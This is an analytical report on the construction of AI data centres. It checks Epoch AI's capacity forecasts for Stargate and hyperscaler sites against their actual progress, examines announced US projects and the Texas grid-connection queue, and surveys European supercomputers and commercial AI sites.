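Electricity causes the most trouble. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* explains that Stargate's developers chose to build their own power plants because a grid connection could take years. Generating equipment then proved scarce too, with manufacturers quoting waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient type that utilities use. Crusoe instead bought turbines derived from aircraft engines, and the developer Vantage ordered more than 670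 piston engines for Shackelford.

Stargate's developers are building a total of 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation, some of it with technology that has never run at this scale. Before the AI boom, fuel cells of the type planned for New Mexico generally powered commercial sites of a few megawatts. Building their own generation is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of buildings and gas plants together at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, while a building with an ordinary power supply typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt.

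Cleanview argues that the grid was faster, since New Carlisle reached a gigawatt before Abilene did. Colossus 2 is a strong counterexample because it runs on its own gas turbines and reached a gigawatt only three months after New Carlisle, despite starting a year later. But SpaceXAI started with an existing building and a former power plant, which most developers don't have. On this evidence, building a power plant can save time, but it can also become the slowest part of the project.

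In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter's power plant. Environmental groups then asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years. Epoch AI's completion date doesn't appear to account for this. Epoch AI took the date in a stormwater permit, the end of 2027, and added a year to be cautious.

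Sites on the grid need substations, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply. At Abilene, an existing 200-megawatt substation could feed the first two buildings, but the full campus needed another with about 1 gigawatt of capacity. The new substation was nearly complete in January 2026, when Building 3 already seemed to have all its cooling and power equipment. Building permits had given a March date for Buildings 3 and 4. Epoch AI dates their opening to 23 May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that they still weren't online.

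During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. The buildings would still appear as operational in a capacity listing during such outages.

A shortage of chips may delay a site's opening, and less efficient chips provide less computing for the same power. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI identified Meta as the possible owner of the Cedar Rapids site and assumed that Meta would install a mix of Nvidia's B300 and newer Rubin chips. The site's projected capacity fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, with no recorded change in power. In June, Epoch AI had expected Cedar Rapids to bring the record back towards its trend in late 2027, but the lower projection makes this less likely.

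Local opposition has so far stopped less capacity, at least among sites where construction has begun. Residents have opposed the Michigan site, but work there continued. Lordstown, Ohio, which has another Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

### The 2025 projections against the outcome

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. That projection can now be checked, but Epoch AI's 2026 ranking uses IT power instead. Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power, for example, correspond to about 1,180 megawatts of facility power.

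For the other sites, the table uses Epoch AI's default overheads of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for Colossus 2. The May figure for Prometheus assumes the same power per H100e as later in the year.

| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Facility power in that month | Passed 1 GW | Facility power, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | about 750 MW | March 2026 | about 1,240 MW |
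| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | about 330 MW | June 2026 | about 1,740 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | about 390 MW | not yet | about 760 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | about 440 MW | not yet | about 810 MW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | about 590 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | about 1,180 MW |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt by its expected date. New Carlisle was two months late, Colossus 2 was four months late, and Abilene was probably four months late. Fairwater Atlanta was still short of a gigawatt eight months after its expected date, and Prometheus was still short six months after its own. By the end of July, only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, although all five had been expected to by then.

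Cleanview's own satellite analysis also found that the New Carlisle site passed 1 gigawatt in March, which gives the result some outside support. The conversion also seems reasonable, because 910 megawatts of IT power at an overhead of 1.2 comes to about 1.1 gigawatts, the total capacity Epoch AI gave for the site in mid-2026.

Assuming a different overhead would not easily bring the two sites that fell short up to a gigawatt. Fairwater Atlanta would need a ratio of almost 1.6, and Prometheus almost 1.5, which is at the top of the usual range. Epoch AI had described Atlanta as borderline from the start. Prometheus missed its projection by more. In January 2026, GlobeSt reported that Epoch AI projected more than 1,360 megawatts at the site by late 2026. If that was facility power, which Epoch AI's map tracked at the time, Prometheus had about 60 percent of it at the end of November. Even this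 estimate depends on an opening date that Epoch AI had forecast rather than observed.

The computing projection for Colossus 2 held up much better than the forecast timing. Epoch AI had expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which is close to its latest estimate, though that estimate is uncertain.

Epoch AI also expected Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin to have about 5 million H100e each when complete. It expected Fairwater to be complete in September 2027, but for Hyperion it gave a date only for the first phase, January 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, and in September it raised the figure to 4.1 million. It hasn't changed the January 2028 date in a year. Since the 5 million referred to the finished site, the lower figures don't necessarily mean that Meta has cut its plans.

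### How the near-term dates have moved since June

Epoch AI's June 2026 series offers another check. It gave expected dates for individual stages, many of them only months away.

| Stage | Date given in June 2026 | Later date or result |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, first building | 15 June 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 17 and 18 | 21 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e | 1 July 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
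| Prometheus at 1.0 million H100e | 1 October 2026 | 770,000 on 30 November |
| Abilene, last two buildings | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Cedar Rapids, first phase | 15 November 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Shackelford, first building | 1 January 2027 | 15 August 2027 |

Five of the seven were delayed by between six weeks and more than seven months. Most of the new dates are estimates, so they may change again.

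The final completion dates have mostly not changed, which leaves less time for the remaining work. At Goodnight, Epoch AI's June dates left more than 13 months between the opening of the second building and the completion of all six in October 2027. The revised dates left less than eight months for Crusoe to bring the other four buildings, with about 800 megawatts, into operation. Epoch AI based the October date on a filing for Building 6, a deadline in the county's tax agreement and the time taken at Abilene. The Abilene comparison now supports that date less well, because Epoch AI assumed that all eight buildings there would take two years and two months, and they seem to have taken two years and five months.

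### The pause at Fairwater Wisconsin

Fairwater Wisconsin has fallen behind schedule, although part of it opened nearly on time. Microsoft planned to have the first chips running there in early 2026, according to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*. Epoch AI had forecast March, and Microsoft announced the opening in mid-April.

Microsoft paused construction of the site's second phase in January 2025. Epoch AI interpreted the pause as a sign that the phase would take longer than planned. In March 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the first phase was "fully on track". That was broadly accurate but didn't cover the land to the northwest, where construction was paused.

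Ten months after the pause began, Epoch AI still expected the whole Fairwater site to be running by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of facility power across four buildings, but called its estimates for this site more speculative than most. By May 2026, contractors had replaced the grading for the original design with grading for nine smaller buildings. Epoch AI moved its expected completion date to May 2028.

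The planned size has changed less than the schedule. The new final capacity of 2,263 megawatts of IT power equals about 2.7 gigawatts of facility power at an overhead factor of 1.2, or nearly 3.2 at 1.4. Planned computing capacity has fallen about 10 percent, from 5 million H100e to 4.5 million. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 889,000 H100e in September 2027, when it was originally supposed to have all 5 million.

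### What this implies for 2028

The 2028 dates are not equally reliable. Some are cautious guesses by Epoch AI that already allow for delay, rather than dates from construction schedules. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* says that sites usually take 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to a gigawatt. That would suggest a date of about the start of 2028 for Milam, but Epoch AI gives the end of that year. Its date for New Mexico has a similar one-year margin, which a long dispute over the gas pipeline could easily use up.

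Other dates allow little time for delays. Epoch AI assumes that all nine new buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin will open two years after grading, although the first building took 33 months from land clearing. The new buildings are smaller, at about 170 megawatts each, so some could open in two years, but all nine are unlikely to open together.

Epoch AI reaches its March 2028 forecast for New Carlisle by counting 22 months from May 2026, when it says foundations for several of the next 14 buildings were visible. But its entry for 3 June describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June entry is right, work was less advanced than Epoch AI assumed, and March 2028 is probably too early.

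Meta could open some of Hyperion's buildings before January 2028, although Epoch AI's timeline shows the whole first phase coming online at once. Two of the buildings had finished roofs and advanced cooling installations in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected new power infrastructure for a 1.8-gigawatt load to be in service by December.

Of the 12.8 gigawatts still to come, about 3.2 are due by the end of 2027, 4.6 in the first half of 2028 and 4.9 in the last quarter of 2028. If every remaining stage ran four months late, as Colossus 2 and probably Abilene did, about 7.8 gigawatts would be running by the end of 2028 and the rest would open in 2029. With an eight-month delay, like the one at Fairwater Wisconsin, about 6.2 gigawatts would be running by the end of 2028, roughly half of the total.

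## US capacity announced but not yet being built

By August 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas power grid, about 90 percent of it for data centres. That is about 30 times the combined IT power of all 99 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list. Most of this capacity will almost certainly never be built. Other announced projects have a tenant, a lease and a delivery date, and some of them will probably be running by 2030. The best guide to whether an announced project will be built is how much its backers would lose by cancelling it.

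### What an announcement commits anyone to

The common kinds of announcement are listed here roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Announcement | What it commits its backers to |
|---|---|
| Spending pledge | Usually nothing enforceable; the amount, date and place can all change |
| Letter of intent | Usually only further negotiation |
| Land purchase | The price of the land, which the buyer may recover by selling it |
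| Grid request | Fees and a deposit, part of which the developer may lose by withdrawing |
| Signed lease | Years of rent, often only once the landlord delivers a finished building |

Nscale, a British data-centre company, has a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia. Unlike many projects, this one has both a named customer and a stated size. But letters of intent normally leave both sides free to withdraw until they sign a final contract, so it would be premature to add the 1.35 gigawatts to Microsoft's total.

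National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft Texas rules for grid connection requests of 75 megawatts or more. A developer that withdrew its request would pay the utility's costs so far and get back only 20 percent of its remaining deposit. Regulators may soften the rule, because a heavy penalty discourages speculative projects from leaving the queue.

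Leases are the most binding commitments, but they also have conditions. In January, OpenAI signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is building the Milam site in Texas (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it signed a much larger lease with SB Energy for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will pay rent there only as capacity becomes available, so the lease will cost it little if SB Energy never finishes the buildings (OpenAI, 2026).

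### Stargate from pledge to named sites

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a joint venture that would invest up to $500 billion over four years. The goal was 10 gigawatts of capacity. Totals published since then differ in what they include.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 GW, $500 billion | The original pledge |
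| July 2025 | Up to 4.5 GW, over $300 billion | OpenAI's agreement with Oracle |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW, over $400 billion | Planned capacity at named sites and with the cloud company CoreWeave |
| April 2026 | Over 10 GW | Capacity that OpenAI had under contract in the United States |
| April 2026 | Over 9 GW | Epoch AI's estimate of the facility power planned at seven sites, most of it not yet built |
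| November 2026 | About 1.2 GW | Estimated facility power running at Abilene |

The September total came from OpenAI (2025), which expected over 5.5 gigawatts from three new Oracle sites and an expansion at Abilene, and 1.5 gigawatts from two new SoftBank sites. These add up to more than 7 gigawatts even without the original Abilene campus or CoreWeave, so some of the figures were probably upper limits.

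OpenAI also expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. It missed that date, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls*, which cites The Information. The joint venture had hired no staff, and the partners disagreed about who was responsible for what. OpenAI tried to build its own data centres, but lenders wouldn't finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It then made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank.

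OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) announced that the company had passed its goal of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, with more than 3 added in the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 gigawatts came from Amazon, which wasn't one of the original partners. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) says Stargate has become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data-centre plans. OpenAI therefore met its goal by counting signed contracts, some of them outside the original partnership, rather than data centres in operation.

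Even so, most of the 10 gigawatts originally promised now has a specific site. Five sites besides Abilene were under construction at the end of November 2026, and Epoch AI had estimated in April that they would have about 8 gigawatts of facility power when finished. Lordstown would add at most 0.3 gigawatts. About an eighth of the promised capacity was therefore running, and about four-fifths belonged to sites where work had begun, although some of the buildings were still only planned.

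It is unclear from OpenAI's announcements whether the 10 gigawatts refers to IT power or facility power. If it refers to IT power, Abilene and the other five sites will supply about 6.7 of the 10 gigawatts, of which 0.8 was running. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the six sites would cost about $256 billion, roughly half of the $500 billion pledged. The partners may be including costs that Epoch AI leaves out, such as power plants, but the gap makes the pledge a poor guide to how much computing capacity they will build.

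### What Stargate dropped or delayed

The clearest cancellation was the Abilene expansion, which OpenAI had called a "potential" 600 megawatts but included in the September total. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*. Oracle called the coverage false, but Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) explains that only the expansion was cancelled and that Oracle was defending progress on the existing campus and its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement.

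The cancellation didn't remove 600 megawatts from the country's future capacity, because Microsoft took over the adjacent land and OpenAI said it would use other sites. When a tenant withdraws, the developer may still build as much computing capacity for someone else.

The SoftBank sites are behind schedule, though their planned size has not changed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027, and that Lordstown would start operating in 2026. Epoch AI saw no large data centre under construction at Lordstown in April 2026 and found no computing power running at Milam in July. Its cautious date for Milam's completion is late 2028. Even if Milam were finished six months before then, it would be more than a year late.

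Nvidia's separate plan to support 10 gigawatts for OpenAI, announced in September 2025, also changed, and by February 2026 it was no longer going ahead in its original form, according to The Decoder. Adding this plan to the Stargate total would give 20 gigawatts, but might count some capacity twice, because the same data centres could have satisfied both promises.

### Larger campuses planned for 2030 and after

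OpenAI's lease in Pike County covers about 8 gigawatts of IT power, more than the six Stargate sites combined. The campus would stand on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant near Piketon. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

The first 800 megawatts can mostly use existing grid equipment, but the rest depends on new gas plants and about 50 miles of high-voltage transmission line. The long-term plan calls for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, but the developer is seeking approval only for a first plant of roughly 2 gigawatts (Data Center Frontier, *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*). O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* gives that plant's exact size as 1.77 gigawatts and reports early public meetings about a second plant of up to 5 gigawatts. Neither plant has approval yet.

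The local agreement is also unfinished. Pike County (2026) published a term sheet on 18 November that allows for up to 17 data-centre buildings. SB Energy would owe $120 million in early payments once it signed a final agreement, whether or not any building was running. The larger yearly payments would apply only to buildings it built. A week later, the county's lawyer told residents, "Nothing has been decided" (Tackett, 2026).

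Nvidia's support makes Pike County more credible than most projects at this stage. The company will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee part of the value of the lease for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, SB Energy would look for another tenant or sell the property. If the proceeds fell short of a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would cover the difference, up to a total of $105 billion. OpenAI would then have to repay Nvidia.

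The guarantee mainly protects whoever finances the land, power supply and buildings. It also concentrates Nvidia's risk, since OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying during a slump in AI demand, when Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling too.

Meta plans 5 gigawatts of capacity for Hyperion in Louisiana, but only a first phase of 2 gigawatts is due by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI projects roughly 2 gigawatts for the site, but there is no comparable evidence for the remaining 3. Mark Zuckerberg has also said that Meta plans to build "tens of gigawatts this decade", much more than the capacity at its known sites.

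Some announced projects have target dates too late to add capacity by 2030. The US Department of Energy has announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, as part of a $100 billion private investment. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) gives the target date as 2032.

### Why the Texas queue is so large

The 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas came from more than 1,800 projects. The total is more than five times the state's record hourly demand of 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

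A developer with money for one data centre can apply for power in several places and build wherever it gets power first, so the same project can appear several times in the queue for grid connections. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, prove that they control a site and pay most of the cost of grid upgrades, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The disclosure rule wouldn't reveal requests in other states, such as Ohio or Virginia.

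ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sorted large requests in September before its first group study of them, known as Batch Zero. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| Category | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load"), conditional | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

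The three groups add up to 496.5 gigawatts, slightly more than the August total. About 13 percent of the capacity reached the top tier, and 61 percent didn't qualify for the study. This sorting doesn't determine which projects will be built, but it supports the view of Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections and told regulators not to approve any more until they had completed it. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers each project's finances, ownership, and power and water use. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped giving new data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to draw power. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop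 issuing permits for data centres.

The environmental agency resumed its normal reviews in mid-November, as KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT planned to complete its audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the 3 November election and takes office on 19 January, has promised her own moratorium, so approvals could stop again even if the audit ends the current pause.

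The pause affects many large data centres, but it doesn't reliably indicate what will happen to the biggest AI sites. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that it doesn't apply to projects that supply their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory. The plans for Shackelford include its own gas supply. Milam may be more exposed because SB Energy has promised to generate most, but not all, of the power on site.

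### Money and chips

Announced projects often have no chip order, but this is weak evidence that they will fail. Chips are among the last things installed in a data centre, and a developer planning for 2030 has good reason to wait for newer models. Data Center Frontier expects several generations of chips to come out while the Pike County campus is being built. Without an order, any estimate of the campus's computing capacity is very uncertain. Servers and networks for 8 gigawatts would cost about $208 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate, in addition to the cost of the buildings that Nvidia's guarantee supports.

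Finance is a more serious problem. Banks spent over six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for Stargate sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Kimani. Investors were wary of lending so much against a single tenant's rent, and the banks eventually had to sell at a discount. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk. Construction at the sites continued, so it appears so far that borrowing has become more expensive but has not stopped.

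The hyperscalers can pay for more of their own construction. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI projected that their cash flow would fall short of their capital spending from the third quarter of 2026 if growth continued at that rate, so future expansion will depend more on lenders and on revenue from AI.

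Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concluded, more optimistically, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from companies such as Amazon and SpaceXAI, which buy the chips and can often borrow more easily than an AI developer. OpenAI has less protection from financing problems at sites that depend on Oracle's credit or on buildings financed against the rent OpenAI will pay. The study's conclusion is stronger for capacity due in the next year or two than for an 8-gigawatt campus due in 2032.

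### Sites that never had an announcement

Companies also build some projects without announcing them, or announce them only after work has begun, as Microsoft did with its Abilene campus. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI found nearby Amazon and Microsoft data centres that it hadn't listed. It also identified an Amazon site in Mississippi by comparing the buildings there with Amazon's in Indiana.

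These discoveries show that Epoch AI's list had gaps, but the owners had not necessarily kept the sites secret. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's Mississippi data centres from a newspaper report.

Texas provides better evidence of secrecy. Jacobs reports that only 28 of 377 data-centre companies answered an earlier state survey. The governor's audit received responses for 95 percent of projects, but these were confidential by default. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their responses. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six had indicated by 3 December that they would agree. ERCOT thought one reason might be concern about revealing exact locations, and offered to publish only the county.

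Announcements can overstate planned capacity and also leave some of it out. A developer without a tenant has a reason to advertise a project, while a hyperscaler that already has land and money may prefer to hide its plans from competitors and local opponents. Nobody knows how much capacity is unannounced, and unannounced projects can fail just as easily as public ones, so they can't be assumed to offset the overstatement.

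### What can be said about 2029 and 2030

The capacity most likely to come online in 2029 is at sites already under construction, where delays of four to eight months would push 5 to 6.6 gigawatts of IT power into that year. Newer projects would add to that.

Equipment and grid delays limit how much newer capacity can open by 2030. Quartz reports that large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, so one ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029. New transmission lines take 5 to 10 years to plan, approve and put into service. A site that needs a long new line and hasn't begun that process is unlikely to be running by 2030. Sites that use an existing connection or have already ordered generators have a better chance.

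Pike County shows how wide the range for 2030 still is. If SB Energy delivered 800 megawatts by the end of 2028 and added the rest at a steady pace until the end of 2032, the site would have about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2030. But the existing grid supply and the first proposed gas plant would together support only about 2 gigawatts after cooling and other overhead. To reach 4.4 gigawatts, the second plant or another large source of power would have to open within four years.

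Both figures are well below the 40 gigawatts that Epoch AI's faster power trend gives for the largest site at the end of 2030, and also below the 6.6 gigawatts from its slower trend. The full campus would have only 8 gigawatts two years later. A company could still announce something larger, but it would be very hard to obtain that much power in time. The announced projects therefore make the faster trend look even less likely.

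Forecasts of total demand don't show how much the industry will build. The forecaster 451 Research expects US data centres, both ordinary and AI, to need 134.4 gigawatts from the grid in 2030, up from 75.8 in 2026. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) expects data centres to use between 9 and 17 percent of US electricity by 2030. That range is 60 percent higher than in its 2024 report, largely because of newly announced projects, according to Quartz. EPRI's forecast is therefore not independent evidence that those projects will be built.

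A site missing from today's lists could still be operating by the end of 2030. Developers have taken about 16 months to open a first building at sites such as New Carlisle and Abilene, so a site where construction starts in early 2029 could have capacity running in time. Its developer would need to secure land, power and financing before construction began, and Epoch AI wouldn't normally list the site until then.

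## European sites in operation or under construction

Every AI site known to be running in Europe has less than a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The largest European sites have roughly 30,000 to 50,000 H100e each, a level that the biggest American sites passed between late 2023 and the summer of 2024. Some of the largest European sites are in Norway. Like the United Kingdom and Switzerland, Norway is outside the European Union, so the tables below mark which sites are in the EU.

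### The public machines

European governments have long paid for scientific supercomputers, and the newer ones contain thousands of AI chips. JUPITER, MareNostrum 5, Leonardo and LUMI belong to EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers. Jean Zay, Alps and Isambard-AI are national machines.

| Machine | Place | In the EU | AI chips | H100e | Power | Opened |
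|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Yes | about 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 16 MW | September 2025 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | Yes | 4,480 H100s | 4,500 | 4 MW | December 2023 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | Yes | 13,824 A100s | 4,400 | 7 MW | November 2022 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | Yes | 11,912 MI250Xs | 2,300 | 7 MW | June 2022 |
| Jean Zay | Orsay, France | Yes | 1,456 H100s | 1,500 | 2 MW | 2019, H100s added in 2024 |
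| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | No | 10,752 GH200s | 10,800 | 7 MW | September 2024 |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, United Kingdom | No | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 | 5 MW | July 2025 |

These figures are approximate and leave out smaller partitions and later upgrades. The H100e column is calculated from the chip counts. Each Nvidia GH200 counts as one H100e because it combines a CPU with a GPU about as fast as an H100. Jean Zay's power is calculated from that of Colossus 1, where 100,000 H100s needed 139 megawatts.

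LUMI's H100e figure is low because its AMD chips are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Measured in 16-bit operations, LUMI would equal about 4,600 H100s, twice that figure.

The five EU machines together have about 37,000 H100e, nearly two-thirds of it in JUPITER. JUPITER opened with about as much computing capacity as each of the two clusters Meta built in late 2023, nearly two years earlier. Pilz and colleagues, whose data end before JUPITER opened, found that traditional supercomputing powers such as Germany and the United Kingdom had come to play only a marginal role in AI supercomputers.

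Researchers apply for a limited allocation of time on these machines, which AI projects share with work in fields such as climate science and physics. Firms mainly get access through the EU's AI Factories programme, which adds AI chips to EuroHPC's supercomputing centres. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned network of 19 AI Factories, with up to 25,000 H100e each, where start-ups, smaller companies and researchers can develop and test AI systems. A start-up whose product attracts many users would normally still have to rent commercial capacity to serve them.

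If all 19 reached the maximum, they would have 475,000 H100e in total, about as much as New Carlisle had in December 2025. Even that comparison overstates what the public machines could provide for any one project. *UK public-sector AI compute* compares British public capacity with American company sites and notes that the American total is not an allocation for public research. A company can devote a large part of its own site to a single model for months, while a public centre has to divide its time among many applicants.

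### The commercial sites

| Site | In the EU | Chip owner | User | Operating power | Operating H100e | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal | Yes | Nscale | Microsoft | 33 MW | 32,000 | Operating, second building under construction (August 2026) |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Yes | unconfirmed | Mistral | up to 44 MW | about 45,000 | Operating (June 2026) |
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Yes | Nebius | Nebius's cloud customers | up to 75 MW | roughly 50,000 | Operating, chips uncertain |
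| Øvrebø, Norway | No | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | 42 MW | 51,000 | Operating (August 2026) |
| Glomfjord, Norway | No | Nscale | not named | 30 MW | unknown | Operating |
| Narvik, Norway | No | Nscale (likely) | Microsoft (likely) | 0 | 0 | Under construction (July 2026), reportedly late |
| Loughton, United Kingdom | No | Nscale (planned) | none since Microsoft withdrew | 0 | 0 | Announced, no grid power until the 2030s (October 2026) |

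The figures for Sines and Øvrebø are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and computing capacity. The H100e figures for the French and Finnish sites are rougher, because they come from chip counts and power figures in company announcements and press reports. The ranking of the four largest operating sites is therefore uncertain, and Sines may well not be the largest in the EU today, though it has the largest expansion under way.

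### Sines

Start Campus's Sines site is on Portugal's Atlantic coast, next to a closed coal-fired power station. The developer chose it for the international undersea cables that land there and for the old plant's seawater intake, which can help cool computers. According to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*, the Portuguese government declared the campus a project of national interest in March 2021, and construction started in April 2022. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* dates the first land clearing to January 2022.

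Start Campus finished the first building, SIN01, in October 2024 without having signed a tenant. The company's marketing chief, Omer Wilson, calls this "a bit of a build of faith" in Capacity's *Data centre of the month* (2026). Nscale later took most of the space to supply Microsoft and installed 12,600 Nvidia GB300 chips there in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI counts the building as an AI site from April 2026, about 17 months after its completion, with 33 megawatts of IT power and 32,000 H100e. Wilson says the building is full at 37.5 megawatts, which is consistent with Epoch AI's lower figure because Nscale doesn't occupy all of it.

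SIN01 took about 34 months from land clearing to completion, compared with 16 months for New Carlisle and Abilene to open their first buildings. But Start Campus had no customer waiting, so the difference is weak evidence of how fast a European contractor can build.

The second building, SIN02, will have about 200 megawatts of IT power and, according to Wilson, 66,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects it to open on 30 September 2027 and to bring the site to 233 megawatts and 472,000 H100e. The site's power would rise sevenfold, but its computing capacity would rise almost fifteenfold because each new chip would supply about 6.7 H100e, compared with 2.5 for a GB300.

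An opening in September 2027 looks early, because Epoch AI saw land being cleared for SIN02 in April 2026, less than 18 months before that date. In August 2026, Wilson said that Start Campus would deliver the first 200 megawatts to Nscale at the end of 2027. If by "deliver" he meant handing over a finished building without chips, as the developer at Shackelford does, the site won't reach 472,000 H100e until 2028.

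Start Campus aims to finish all six planned buildings, totaling 1.2 gigawatts, by 2030. SIN01 and SIN02 would account for about a fifth of that, so the other four would have to average roughly 240 megawatts each. Epoch AI has noted what look like two more buildings going up on an adjacent plot, with the outline of another and land clearing to the east. Some of the remaining 970 megawatts may therefore already be under construction, but Epoch AI doesn't yet project any computing capacity for it.

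The campus's cooling is more conventional than its publicity suggests. Construction Digital describes seawater as SIN01's main cooling method, while Epoch AI lists ordinary chillers and cooling towers at the site. Wilson says the full seawater system will come with SIN02 and needs a lot of pipework, and that conventional cooling will support some of the computing until then.

Microsoft plans to use Sines for inference, providing its AI assistant, Copilot, to companies in the EU. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone will train a frontier model there, although 472,000 H100e would be enough for some very large training runs.

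### Mistral and Nebius

The French company Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large AI models, has its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris. AIwire's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France* (2025) announced it in March 2025 as a joint project of the cloud company Fluidstack and Eclairion, which builds modular data centres. The two companies promised Europe's largest GPU supercomputer. Three months later, Nvidia described a first phase of 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems", according to Digitalisation World's *Europe builds AI infrastructure with NVIDIA*.

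That first deployment was running by June 2026 at a site with 44 megawatts of power, according to ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026), which cites the company. The "systems" could be packages of two GPUs each, but 36,000 GPUs would need about 77 megawatts at the rate seen at Colossus 2, far more than the site has. 18,000 GPUs would need about 39 megawatts before cooling, which is within the site's limit. With that number, the site has about 45,000 H100e, around 40 percent more than Sines. This estimate relies on a company statement, and no satellite study has confirmed it.

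Mistral aims to have a total of 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027, less than a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, may have the largest operating site in the EU. Datacenter Forum's *Nebius to triple capacity at Finland data center to 75 MW* (2024) reports that the expansion at Mäntsälä would make room for up to 60,000 GPUs. The Energy Mag's *Nebius Plans 310 MW AI Data Center in Finland* describes the expansion as preceding the company's newer project. With chips like the H100, 75 megawatts would support roughly 50,000 H100e, and more with newer chips. Nebius's figure describes what the building can supply, not how many chips are installed.

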